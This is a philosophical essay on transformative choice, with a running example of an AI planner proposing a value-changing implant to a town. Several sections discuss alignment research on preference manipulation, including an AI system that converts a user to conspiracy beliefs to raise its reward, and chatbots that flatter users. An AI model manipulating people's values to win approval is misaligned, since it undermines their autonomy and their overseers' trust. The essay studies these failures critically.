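A threshold of 0.375 is useful only to someone who has a view about w. Pettigrew finds few rational requirements on w, and says that those he does find are closer to moral ones. Mostly he offers considerations to reflect on.

He denies that anyone must adopt equal weights, even though they look neutral. They would lead the woman in the oppressive society to adapt to the oppression instead of reducing it. If she has one past self, one present self and one future self, training herself to approve is worth (2 + 2 + 6)/3, or about 3.3, while the reforms are worth 3. He also thinks equal weights would leave some people alienated from their own decisions.

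His alternative comes from Parfit, who thought that many ethical questions depend less on whether two selves belong to the same person than on how closely they are connected. Selves are connected by shared memories and beliefs. People share fewer of these with more distant selves, so someone might reasonably give those selves less weight.

Pettigrew thinks the values a person has given up can still count in her decisions when her past selves made sacrifices that benefit her now, though many philosophers think she should ignore those values. His character Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, studying hard and seeing less of her friends, and then suddenly lost interest and wanted to do particle physics. Her earlier selves' work earned her the university place she now wants to take up. He compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up her own pursuits to educate her.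 The young woman could reasonably consider her grandmother's wishes when deciding about university, and he thinks Blandine may treat her past selves' wishes in the same way.

In the town, counting past years would make the verdict depend on age. Suppose, for illustration, that every adult year gets equal weight and that residents have always felt about the proposed life as they do now. Two women, aged 30 and 60, gave identical ratings. The younger has 12 adult years behind her and 50 ahead, so the plan scores 55.8 for her and she should accept it. The older has 42 behind her and 25 ahead, so the plan scores 41.9 for her and she should refuse it.

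Shared values are the third kind of connection, and the one that matters most for a transformative plan. Pettigrew suggests giving a later self less weight the further its values are from present ones, counting only values that bear on the decision. For example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that when he retires he will want to keep it for his children. If his later self's weight were fixed, a strong enough wish to keep the money would outweigh everything he cares about today. Reducing that weight as the disagreement grows prevents his later self from overriding his present values merely by being more extreme.

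Pettigrew gives no exact formula for the town to use. A crude one would set the weight on later values at 1, minus the change in a resident's rating of the new life divided by 100. With the planner's three groups, this gives:

| Share of residents | Rating now | Rating later | Weight on later values | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 80 | 0.50 | 55 |
| 30% | 30 | 45 | 0.85 | 42.75 |
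| 10% | 30 | 5 | 0.75 | 11.25 |

The expected score is about 47, so the plan loses. (The rating of the old life drops from 50 to 20 in every group. Including that change would lower all three weights without altering their order.) This rule makes it hard for a planner to win by promising more and more delight. No group can score above 55, and one that came to rate the new life at 100 would score only 51. But the rule also lowers the scores of people who have discovered something good, and it gives the misery of the 10% more weight than the happiness of the 60%. A reviewer might welcome that caution in an irreversible plan, but she should realise that it comes from the rule itself.

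The calculation also gives a different result if she applies the same rule to the average resident. The average rating rises from 30 to 62, the later weight is 0.68, and the plan scores about 52 and wins. Pettigrew's own version has a similar weakness, which he illustrates with an objection from the philosopher Matthias Hild. Two friends are considering a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura would give the biopic 3 and the drama −5, and is 75% confident that it is the biopic. Noni would give the biopic −5 and the drama 3, and is 75% confident that it is the drama. Each therefore values going at 1, and staying at home is worth 0, so they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds score −1, and they should stay at home.

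Pettigrew's answer is to use a level of detail that settles everything any past, present or future self cares about. For the town, that favours using the three groups rather than the average, and probably splitting the groups further. The reviewer should not let the planner choose how finely to divide the residents after it has seen the results.

### Whether a later self is another person

Paul objected in 2022 that this approach treats one's future self as another person. That does seem an odd way to think about one's own life. Someone who saves for old age normally thinks she is saving for herself, not being fair to someone else. If she expects an experience to change her, she may want to know whether to become that person, and weighing the values of her present and future selves doesn't obviously answer that.

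Pettigrew's book came before the objection, but it contains part of a reply. He says that a person is an enduring thing, which exists as fully on her fifth birthday as on her fiftieth, as well as a body made up of selves. He also notes that people already talk this way when they say "I was a different person then" after a deep change. On his view, later selves are not quite strangers to the present one, because the connections between selves affect how much each one counts. This makes the picture less strange, but the present self still has to weigh up her successors, which is what Paul objects to.

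The objection matters less for a town than for a prospective parent, since a town really is made up of different people whose interests somebody has to combine. It matters again when a reviewer sets the weights. A resident may have some right to give less weight to her later self because its values are very different from hers, but it isn't clear that a reviewer may do this on her behalf.

### Putting the ratings on one scale

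The weighted sum also requires a point to be worth the same on the later scale as on the present one. Pettigrew compares combining scores from mismatched scales to averaging the Earth's temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. Suppose residents give higher marks once they have settled in, so that their later 62 equals 55 on their present scale. The new life then scores 30w + 55(1 − w), which beats 50 only if w is below 0.2. If their later 62 is worth 50 or less on the present scale, the new life cannot score above 50 at any weight.

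The trouble comes from how people measure utility. One standard method is to assign numbers to the best and worst outcomes a person can think of, say 100 and 0, and offer her gambles between them. If she values her present life the same as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, her present life gets 50. This method compares her own outcomes with one another, but it can't compare her 50 with anyone else's because the two end points are arbitrary. Economists have long argued about whether such comparisons between people are possible. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with pointing out, in 2015, that the same problem arises between different selves of one person. Aneri's 3 and 10 can't be compared unless something links the scale she uses now to the scale she would use as a police officer.

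If residents take 0 and 100 to be the worst and best lives they can imagine, comparing the town's ratings requires something like the assumption that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best equally good. Pettigrew objects that a man who kept imagining more horrible fates would then value his lemon ice cream more each time, since everything above the bottom of the scale would move up. A new sense could well stretch the scale too. If the implant showed residents a best possible life two and a half times as far above the worst as the best one they can imagine today, their old life would fall from 50 to 20 on the new scale even though they valued it exactly as before. Their rating of 62 would equal 155 on the present scale, and the plan would win for any w below 0.84. The reviewer cannot tell from the ratings alone whether this has happened or whether residents have come to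 value their old life less.

Pettigrew considers other proposals. The economist John Harsanyi thought that a person could compare two friends' situations by imagining being each of them in turn. But if Paul is right, a person can't do this with the self they would be after a transformative experience. Jacob Ross, writing about how to choose between moral theories, looked for two things whose value the theories agree on. Aneri might similarly say that becoming a police officer has not changed how much she values chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But she needs to rate whole lives, and every life includes a career, so the value of each has changed.

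She can still say that the gap between chocolate and vanilla is as wide as before. That fixes the size of a point but not the zero of the scale, and her choice depends on both. For example, adding 10 to every rating by the later residents raises the new life's score by 10(1 − w) but leaves the present life's at 50, because those residents exist only if the town accepts the plan.

Pettigrew's solution is to match intervals. A person compares the size of a change in her values with the gap between two things she used to value differently, so she doesn't need to find something whose value has stayed the same. Aneri might say that the value she places on living as a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream has risen by as much as she used to value eating chocolate over eating vanilla. Two such judgements are enough to fix both the size of a point and the start of the scale.

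A resident of the town might convert between her earlier and later scales as follows. Before the change, she rates her current life at 50, the same life without her closest friend at 25, the same life with a job she dislikes at 32, and the new life at 30. Two years later, she says her rating of the new life has risen by as much as losing her friend would have lowered her earlier rating, which puts the new life at 55 on her old scale. She also says her rating of the old life has fallen by as much as the bad job would have lowered it, which puts the old life at 32. If she now rates the two lives at 62 and 20, a gap of 42 points on her later scale matches a gap of 23 on her earlier one. A later point is therefore worth about 0.55 of an earlier point, and she should approve the plan only if w is below 0.2.

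Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, because they only have to compare differences and never have to judge how strong a desire is in absolute terms. That seems right, but the resident can make the comparison only after the change, when she has to remember how much her friend's company used to matter to her. The comparison is needed before the town decides, which in practice means finding people who have been through something similar.

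### People who have lived both lives

People who have lived both lives may not be the best judges of the whole question, even if they are the best judges of the scale. *What must be lost* (Bailey, 2023) gives reasons to doubt how much they would still know about the old life. John Stuart Mill's test for pleasures gives authority to those who have experienced both. A similar test would favor the new life in the town, where 10,000 people would soon have lived both lives and nine out of ten would say the new one was better.

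Bailey is interested in changes of sensibility. By "sensibility" she means a person's emotional orientation to the world, which makes one scene strike them as beautiful and another as dull. As a child she loved anything gilded and ornate, especially the work of the French rococo painter Fragonard. Now she likes only symmetry and plain forms, and finds that sort of painting too sweet. She argues that a change like this brings knowledge but also threatens it.

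One danger is that people partly reconstruct their past experiences, filling the gaps with what they think and feel now. According to psychological studies, people who are not in pain misremember how past pain felt, and people who are not on holiday misremember how much they enjoyed their holidays. Linda Levine and her colleagues studied how people recall their feelings about events such as a political candidate's defeat. The more a person's view of the event had changed since, the less accurately they remembered their original emotion, and the effect seems to grow with time. People rarely misremembered whether the feeling had been pleasant or unpleasant, but they did misjudge how strong it was. This is a problem for matching intervals, a method that depends on the strength of earlier feelings.

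Bailey's other point holds even for someone with an excellent memory. She remembers admiring Fragonard's *The Swing*, and has some memory of how the admiration felt, but she can no longer see the painting as beautiful, so her old response no longer makes sense to her. The frilliness that used to delight her now immediately strikes her as awful, which prevents her from feeling the old delight. Similarly, she says, someone who despises trees might correctly predict that a giant sequoia will awe his friends, and still be unable to see why it would.

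A settled resident could be in the same position about an evening alone in her old flat, when she had no idea how anyone else was feeling. She might remember enjoying such evenings but underrate how much, and she might be baffled that anyone would want one. Her 20 would then be good evidence of how the old life looks from the new one, but weaker evidence of how good it was for her at the time.

Bailey criticizes Paul's account of authentic choice, in which a person who has already had an experience knows enough to choose it again. If a change of sensibility can erase that knowledge, someone who wants to return to an earlier way of life may have the same difficulty as someone choosing a new one. According to Bailey, Paul has since accepted that knowledge of what some experiences are like, including pain, may not last, for reasons other than transformation.

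She does not claim that the loss is total. People feel nostalgia, which would hardly be possible if they had no sense of what the past was like. The loss of understanding also troubles people to different degrees. Someone who believes that things are beautiful only in relation to her current tastes will not think she has lost sight of anything. Someone who decides that her old reactions were mistaken may take her bafflement at them as a sign of progress. The experiments concern feelings towards particular events, which are much smaller than a way of life. Crockett's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the loss of access to earlier experience among the open research questions.

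Even so, Bailey's argument supports a more limited role for people who have lived both lives. They know more than anyone about the new life while they are living it, but people still living the old life are better witnesses to that one. Of the four ratings in the town's case, only the 62 and the 50 are first-hand. The 30 is the residents' guess about a life they have not lived, and the 20 is a judgement from memory by people who have changed. This is a reason to compare each life on its own terms and to give present values a low weight in Pettigrew's sum.

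That argument is about evidence, though, and the young Pyotr feared a change in his values. He expected his older self to know exactly what it was like to own a great estate, but he objected that this older man would care about the wrong things. Better information about how the estate would feel would not have reassured him. A resident who thinks people ought to be able to keep their feelings to themselves might object to the implant for the same reason.

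The town could at least limit the harm from faulty memory by keeping written records. Before any trial, participants would rate their lives and several variations on them, such as life without a close friend, and give their reasons. Two years later, they would try to recall those ratings before seeing the record. If they misremembered the gaps between ratings by 15 points on average, the reviewer would know not to put much trust in a matched interval of 25. The record would also preserve the reasons, which a changed resident might no longer be able to give, although reading them may only remind her that she once found them convincing.

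She could also look for people who have kept both ways of seeing. Bailey mentions people who move between very different social worlds with a separate sensibility for each, whom the philosopher María Lugones called "world-travellers". For the town, these might be people who spend the working week in a communal household and the weekend in a home of their own, or cochlear implant users who are at ease with the device on or off. They can probably compare two lives better than anybody else because the change did not overwrite what they cared about before. The residents whom the planner expects to rate the old life at 20 may not keep their earlier values in this way.

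## Telling real endorsement from approval the plan itself produced

The planner forecasts that 90% of residents will prefer the new life once they have settled into it. Their approval could be informative, because people who have lived with a change usually know more about it than anyone else. But the plan would also alter what these residents want, and that alone can produce approval. Before counting the 90% in the plan's favour, a reviewer needs to know whether residents would approve because of what they had learned about the new life or only because the plan had changed what they want.

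### Being glad either way

People often make decisions by predicting how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. She then applies the same reasoning to the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, who could have a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, Stevie will probably become a happy deaf adult whose friendships, interests and character owe a lot to his deafness. His parents will love the person he has become and won't wish he were someone else, so they can predict that they will be glad they refused.

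Harman thinks the parents' predicted gladness is no reason to refuse the implant, even though that gladness would be reasonable. She sets aside cases where gladness would be unreasonable, such as when a drug leads someone into terrible choices and keeps her happy about them, and cases where it would rest on misleading evidence. Stevie's parents will understand their situation accurately and will be right to love him as he is. But they would also be glad if they chose the implant, because they would then love a son who could hear. If predicted gladness settled the matter, they should both refuse the implant and accept it.

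She traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and will then be no worse placed to judge facts or values. Some philosophers accept a similar rule for beliefs, that a person should treat a better-informed future self as an expert. The principle fails for desires because a choice can create the attachments that later justify it. Stevie's parents will have a good reason to be glad of the son they have, but they don't have that reason while he is a baby who could still grow up either way. Gladness about the paper is different, since it reflects something already true on the evening itself, such as a deadline.

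The town's residents would also be glad of the reviewer's decision either way. If she approves the plan, 9,000 of them will prefer the new life. If she rejects it, they will keep their present values and be glad she refused.

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines the same reasoning when one person decides for another. In one of its cases, an old clown from the Fratellini family said on French television that his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that he blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it doesn't justify what he did. Howard thinks that future attitudes can help to justify a decision only if the person deciding compares the attitudes in every relevant future. The father would therefore also have had to consider that his son would hardly have complained about being left with sound legs.

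For the town, this comparison is more useful than the 90%. If the reviewer approves the plan, 1,000 people will rate their lives at 5 and can fairly complain. If she rejects it, 6,000 people will miss a life they would have rated at 80, but probably nobody will complain, because they will never know what they missed. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that she chose well.

### Adaptive preferences

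The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave another reason to distrust later approval in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He thought that people's wants often adjust, without their noticing, to what they can get, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called the results adaptive preferences and distinguished them from preferences that people learn or shape on purpose. Someone who moves from the city to the country and comes to prefer it may have learned something about country life, in which case she should still prefer it when she is free to move back. If she prefers the city again as soon as she moves back, her preference for the country was probably adaptive.

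Residents can't return to their old life after the first year, so they may devalue it because they can't have it back, which is known as sour grapes. The planner forecasts that their rating of the old life will fall from 50 to 20, and the reviewer should ask when. A steady fall during the first year, while they can still leave, would suggest that they are learning something. If the rating stays near 50 until they can no longer leave and then drops, it looks like sour grapes.

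She could easily take this suspicion too far. Disabled people often rate their lives about as highly as other people do, and many observers dismiss those ratings as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns in *The Minority Body* (2016) that these observers may be wrong, because calling a preference distorted assumes that the person's situation is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. An observer who has never been disabled may make that assumption and use it to discount the people who know most about living with a disability.

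Stevie's case shows how easily people can make the assumption without noticing. Harman believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, though her criticism of the reasoning doesn't depend on that belief. Howard sees no sufficient reason to think that Stevie's life would go better with the implant, and points out that many members of the Deaf community would reject the comparison. Likewise, a reviewer who discounts the settled residents' 62 because she can't imagine enjoying an implant is relying on the limits of her own imagination, which aren't evidence about the residents. To call their approval adaptive, she needs evidence of how it came about.

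### Ranking plans by approval

An AI planner makes the problem worse because it can compare thousands of designs. Suppose it also has a modest plan, with a shorter working week and better buses, that would not change residents' values. Residents would rate life under this plan at 60 on average, and 70% would prefer it to their present life. If the planner ranks plans by forecast approval, the original plan ranks higher, with 90% approval against 70%.

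That lead depends on the 3,000 people in the middle group, who approve only because they come to think less of their old lives. If the planner instead compared each person's new life with the score of 50 she gives her life today, approval would fall to 60%, and the modest plan would win.

A plan can produce its own approval even if the planner doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. It can gain approval by improving life as people already judge it, or by changing how they judge it. Money and geography limit the improvements, so in a large enough search the top-ranked plans will tend to include some that change how people judge their lives.

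Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this worry formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually describe an AI system's task with a single reward function, which scores every action by one fixed standard. In the new model, the score also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action may therefore score well by one state of mind and badly by another, and the system's actions can change θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every state of mind the person could reach.

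Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, the total after three exposures is +100, so its best policy is to convert him and keep exposing him.

They also prove a more general result about cases where one irreversible step changes a person's values. If her average score afterwards would be higher than the best average she could reach without the change, a system that maximizes the sum of her scores will make the change, provided it looks far enough ahead.

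The planner's decision about the town can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose residents rate the new life at 30 in each of the first two years, which are difficult, and at 62 in every year after that, against a steady 50 for the old one. Over five years the new life totals 246 and the old one 250, so the planner leaves the town alone. Over six years the totals are 308 and 300, so it goes ahead, even though its forecast of how residents will feel is the same.

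A planner that looks only a short way ahead is also unsafe. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon will choose it when one with a longer horizon may not.

### Eight ways to count changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give such a system. The last column gives verdicts on the town, assuming that residents' values would not change without the plan.

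| Objective | Whose values count | Main fault | The town's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please | Approve, given a long enough horizon |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores everything that earlier selves thought | Approve (62 against 20) |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those values in, or make the later self miserable | Reject (30 against 50) |
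| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve them | Reject |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have anyway | Often permits almost nothing | Reject |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, about the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and weakens the system | Reject, if the first months go badly |
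| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | Often permits only inaction | Reject |

Video recommendation systems that learn from clicks come close to using real-time reward. Developers usually train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

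A system that optimizes initial reward can still change a person's values, though it seems safe because it ignores future values and so has no apparent reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he knows it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his present ambition will push him into poetry, and he will hate it once he is a poet. The system would keep encouraging him, because it still scores his life by the ambition he has lost.

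ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Among the options that pass, it picks one that can't be improved by the standards of one state without becoming worse by those of another. The full plan fails because it scores 20 points below the old life by present values. The shorter working week might pass alone, since residents would probably like it whichever values they held. A reviewer could use the rule to find the parts of a plan that she can approve without deciding whose values matter. For the implant, the rule allows only leaving things as they are, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this would happen in many settings.

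The paper's examples are small and artificial, and they assume that the system already knows how everybody's preferences will develop. That assumption strengthens the conclusion, because the objectives fail even with perfect forecasts. The paper also points out that the same numbers would fit if Bob were a pupil who hated lessons until he learned to enjoy them. In that case, most people would be glad that the system persisted. The reviewer therefore has to look at what caused the ratings to change.

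### Tests for legitimate change

Governments faced a version of this problem before AI planners did. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, on the condition that they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". This condition works when a canteen puts fruit at eye level, but it breaks down when a nudge changes the values people judge by, a worry Paul and Sunstein raised in 2019. The reviewer would find that the town's plan meets the condition if she asked settled residents, but not if she asked present ones.

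Pettigrew accepted the criticism and proposed replacing the test with his weighted sum of earlier and later values. That gives the reviewer a single answer once she has chosen the weights. But unless she adjusts the weights for how residents came to their views, two residents who gave the same ratings would count equally, even if one had changed her mind through experience and the other through a drug in the water supply.

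*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a test in which an AI system tries to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought harder. This test counts changes in preference that come from learning but not those that come from a drug. To try it on the town, the reviewer could give some residents everything short of the experience itself, such as long conversations with nurses and with people who live communally. Suppose their rating of the new life rises from 30 to 40. Information would then account for 10 of the 32 points by which the planner expects the rating to rise. The test can't show whether the other 22 would come from an alteration of their values or, if Paul is right, from learning what it is like to sense other people's emotions, which no conversation can teach.

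Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that when someone's values really change, neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. They suggest that a general-purpose AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than anybody's preferences. It would admit uncertainty about what a person values, help them understand a hard choice without claiming to know the best option, and let their values grow without manipulating them. A planner that followed these standards would show the reviewer several plans and explain what each would do to residents' values, instead of giving her one plan with 90% beside it. She would still have to decide which of those effects counted as manipulation.

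In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract for a 2023 workshop, the AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change happens, whatever the person ends up valuing. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts for weeks until he learns to appreciate it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. A third watches jazz videos that a recommendation system feeds him until he is obsessed. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far each person directs the process and can slow, stop or reverse it, which puts the third case somewhere between the other two.

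The town does well on this test for the first year, when a resident can have the implant switched off or move out. It does badly after that, because she can do neither and her values may still be changing. The planner could improve its plan by making the implant removable at any time, which would change the project more than any adjustment to the forecast. The test seems too strict in one way, because parents can't turn back either, and few people think this makes their love for their children illegitimate. Ammann offers the test as a starting point. Her concern about preventing legitimate change also applies to the reviewer, who would keep the town's values fixed if she rejected every plan that altered them.

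In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose an AI system that tries to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. They set out five such limits, which they call meta-preferences because the limits concern how a person's preferences should develop. The town's plan fares differently on each.

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. The implant might breach it by setting a resident's wish to be alone against her sense of duty to a neighbour whose distress she can feel.
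- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, should not wish that things had gone differently. For the 90%, the plan passes.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make people's factual mistakes worse. A planner that described the implant as being like a very perceptive friend would probably break this rule.
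- Empowerment requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she really values. The plan fails here once the first year is over.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since the more completely a plan changes people, the more easily it passes. Bounded influence has to make up for this. Suppose the reviewer uses ratings as a rough measure and allows a shift of 5 points a year. If residents' rating of the old life fell by 30 points over two years, the yearly shift would be three times the limit, but the same fall over six years would stay within it. She would also need a limit on the total shift, which Kanwal and Tran include. They leave open the size of both limits and the choice of comparison. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is wrong for people whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination and may need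 to change a good deal.

Designers choose the limits, but a reviewer can also ask residents directly what they think of the change. Two people might both rate the new life at 30, though one would be pleased to become someone who enjoyed it and the other dreads the idea. Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't explicitly represent this difference, and they suggest letting reward functions score the change from one state of mind to another. Residents' answers have an advantage over later approval because they come before the plan has had any effect. Paul's objection that people can't know much about who they would become still applies, and residents might be wrong about what they would mind.

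### Reasoned change and noise

All of these tests assume that somebody can find out why a person changed her mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, show how hard that is even for small judgements over a fortnight. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including dependent children, time on the waiting list, past drinking, and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session with the details in a new order. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five planned sessions.

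On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on which comparison it was. They were less consistent when the choice was harder for them and when they weighed more features. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the way she decided was changing too. They split the participants at the median on both measures:

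| | Steady way of deciding | Changing way of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 | 49 |
| Changing answers | 55 | 153 |

Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the last group than for the 147 steadiest. In three of the four tests by session, predictions for the last group also got worse as more time passed since training.

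The 196 people with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and ignored most of the description, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, so that their later choices expressed better-formed views. An AI system should probably follow the later choices in the second case and perhaps not in the first, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell which happened from a record of choices without information about people's reasons. Their participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, so doctors making real decisions might be steadier.

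Noise of this kind can't explain the planner's forecast, because random changes of mind go in both directions and the forecast is that every group of residents will mark down the old life by 30 points. But it could easily affect the reviewers. Suppose a panel of 20 approves the plan by 11 votes to 9, and each member has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer a week later. There is about a 40% chance that the second vote would not produce a majority. The town can measure this noise by asking panel members the same questions twice before the trial fortnight. If 15% of their answers change between those two rounds and 18% change over the trial, they have probably learned very little from the trial.

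A larger shift in one direction would show that something had changed the panel members, though it might be fatigue or group pressure. Their reasons would help identify the cause, especially if they wrote them down each time they voted. The reviewer can check a member's claim that her housemates quarrel less than she had feared, but if she says she no longer needs evenings alone, nobody else can easily tell where that new preference came from.

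## Choosing when no estimate can be trusted

A reviewer may make all these checks and still not trust any of the ratings. Nobody has lived with the implant, the planner chose its own evidence, and she can't tell how much of the residents' later approval the plan itself would produce, but she still has to vote. Several philosophers have proposed ways to make a transformative choice without knowing how good the new life would be.

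People often decide about their own lives without adding up values. According to the Stanford entry, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked people to imagine choosing between a partner they clicked with and one who was a better match according to a method they had to assume was accurate. Participants leaned strongly towards the partner they clicked with, and generally preferred intuition to deliberation when a choice seemed to involve being true to themselves.

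Ullmann-Margalit's notes to *Big Decisions* include two more examples. A psychologist deciding whether to move to another university got halfway through a balance sheet of pros and cons, saw that it wasn't coming out right, and felt she had to find more pluses for the other side. The Danish poet Piet Hein recommended tossing a coin when unable to decide, because while it is in the air a person suddenly knows what she is hoping for. He didn't think the coin should settle the matter.

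Methods such as tossing a coin can show someone what she already wants. A reviewer who hopes the coin will land against the plan has learned something about her present values, but not whether those values should decide the matter.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own answer is to choose on the basis of revelation. She thinks a would-be parent should ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she will become, instead of asking what it would be like for her. The would-be parent can answer the first question now, because she can want to find something out without knowing what she will find. She can rationally have a child if she wants to discover this, or rationally refuse if she would rather keep the life she knows. The choice is also her own, since it rests on whether she wants to know and not on other people's reports.

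The planner's ratings would then play no part in a town resident's choice. One resident might long to know what it is like to sense a neighbour's joy and accept the implant for that reason, while another might lack that curiosity and refuse. Both would choose rationally, but the reviewer could not use their answers to reach a verdict on a plan that covers everyone.

Bykvist thinks revelation, or learning what an experience is like, is reason enough for a traveller to try durian when it is safe and nothing else is at stake. But someone who gave that reason for joining a war or having a child would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. Large choices involve other people, careers and moral duties. Paul accepts that such things matter, and Bykvist takes her to be discussing cases where a person can set them aside. He doubts that many life-changing decisions are like that.

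Bykvist also argues that appealing to revelation brings back the problem it was meant to solve. If a discovery has subjective value because of what it is like to make it, the chooser needs to know what making it is like. He says that discovering the taste of Vegemite felt quite different from discovering what it is like to be a parent. Paul could reply that discoveries have enough in common for past ones to serve as a guide. But then a would-be parent could use the same method to estimate the value of parenthood from her experience of lost sleep, strong attachment and devotion to someone vulnerable, without appealing to revelation.

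Bykvist's remedy is to ignore how discovery feels and say that some people want to know what a life is like. That seems right, but it makes curiosity one reason among several. A resident who trusted her present rating of 30 for the new life would need to value finding out at more than 20 points before it could justify giving up a life rated 50. If she trusted no ratings, she couldn't say whether her curiosity was strong enough.

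Seeking revelation also doesn't help when both options are new. Suppose the planner offers a second plan, with implants that sense the Earth's magnetic field, as some animals do. Both plans promise discovery, so wanting discovery is no reason to prefer either. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that someone who wants revelation for its own sake has no way to value one revelation above another.

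A person who chooses for revelation can also neglect the people who live with the result, such as the child of a curious parent. Paul might reply that this is a moral objection, and that it would apply equally to a parent who chose out of self-interest. That reply helps someone who is asking only what is good for herself, but not a reviewer who approves the plan because she would like to see what happens, since her decision mostly affects other people, in this case 10,000 of them.

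Even for a curious resident, the argument supports only part of the plan. During the first year, while she could still go back, she could learn a good deal about what it is like to sense emotions. Finding out who she would become might take much longer, and she would have to give up the option of going back.

### Reasons one only partly grasps

Callard developed her alternative in *Aspiration* (2018). She thinks people can rationally work towards a good they don't yet understand. Someone who wants to appreciate fine wine can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes. She has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of the good she wants, but it gives her a reason to start learning. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, meaning a provisional one that anticipates a fuller reason the learner will have later.

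On this view, transformations are less abrupt than Paul's examples suggest. People who are thinking about having children often spend a long time reading, talking to parents and picturing family life. When they say "let's do it", they are already partway through a longer change, much of which they have directed themselves. Their choice is authentic because they have thought about who they hope to become.

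Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, suggests that children similarly tend to want to grow up, even though they sense that adults have different priorities. A medical student may want the values of a good doctor without knowing exactly what they are. Children can watch adults and medical students can watch doctors, which gives them an imperfect idea of what they will gain and which of their present concerns they may lose.

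The town's residents cannot watch anyone who already has the implant. Blackford argues that this lack of predecessors makes radical enhancement, a large increase in human abilities beyond their present limits, closer to what Callard would call adventure. Callard's example is a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself", with no particular idea of what she hopes to find. Blackford calls enhancement doubly unknown because it would transform people and nobody has been through it. He thinks this is a reason to hesitate, but a weaker one in a society where many people had already made the change.

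A defender of Callard could answer that an aspirant needs some grasp of the good she seeks, but not of the experience that leads to it. A resident who finds other people hard to read might long to understand them better, and she already has some idea of why that would be good, so she could aspire to understand her neighbours. It is less clear that she could aspire to live with the implant, since feeling their grief every night might make her more compassionate or might numb her.

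Aspiration justifies some parts of the plan better than others. Residents can visit communal households, meet people who have lived in them for years and gradually come to appreciate what those people like about them. Residents who want this have a good reason to try it. The implant has no experienced users yet, so it remains an adventure. Residents also cannot leave the plan after a year, whereas a wine student can stop going to classes if she finds that she was wrong about wine. That freedom matters because a provisional reason can be mistaken. A recruit to Ammann's jazz cult, for example, might sincerely say he aspires to appreciate jazz.

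A reviewer also cannot aspire on behalf of residents. If 4,000 people want closer ties with their neighbours and 6,000 are content as they are, the hopes of the 4,000 give the others no reason to change.

### Committing when the reasons run out

Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes two ways a choice can transform a person. The choice can lead to an event that transforms them, such as becoming a parent, or the act of choosing can itself transform them. Chang thinks the event-based cases, the kind Paul and Ullmann-Margalit discuss, raise no difficulty for the standard approaches to rational choice. She is more interested in the choice-based cases.

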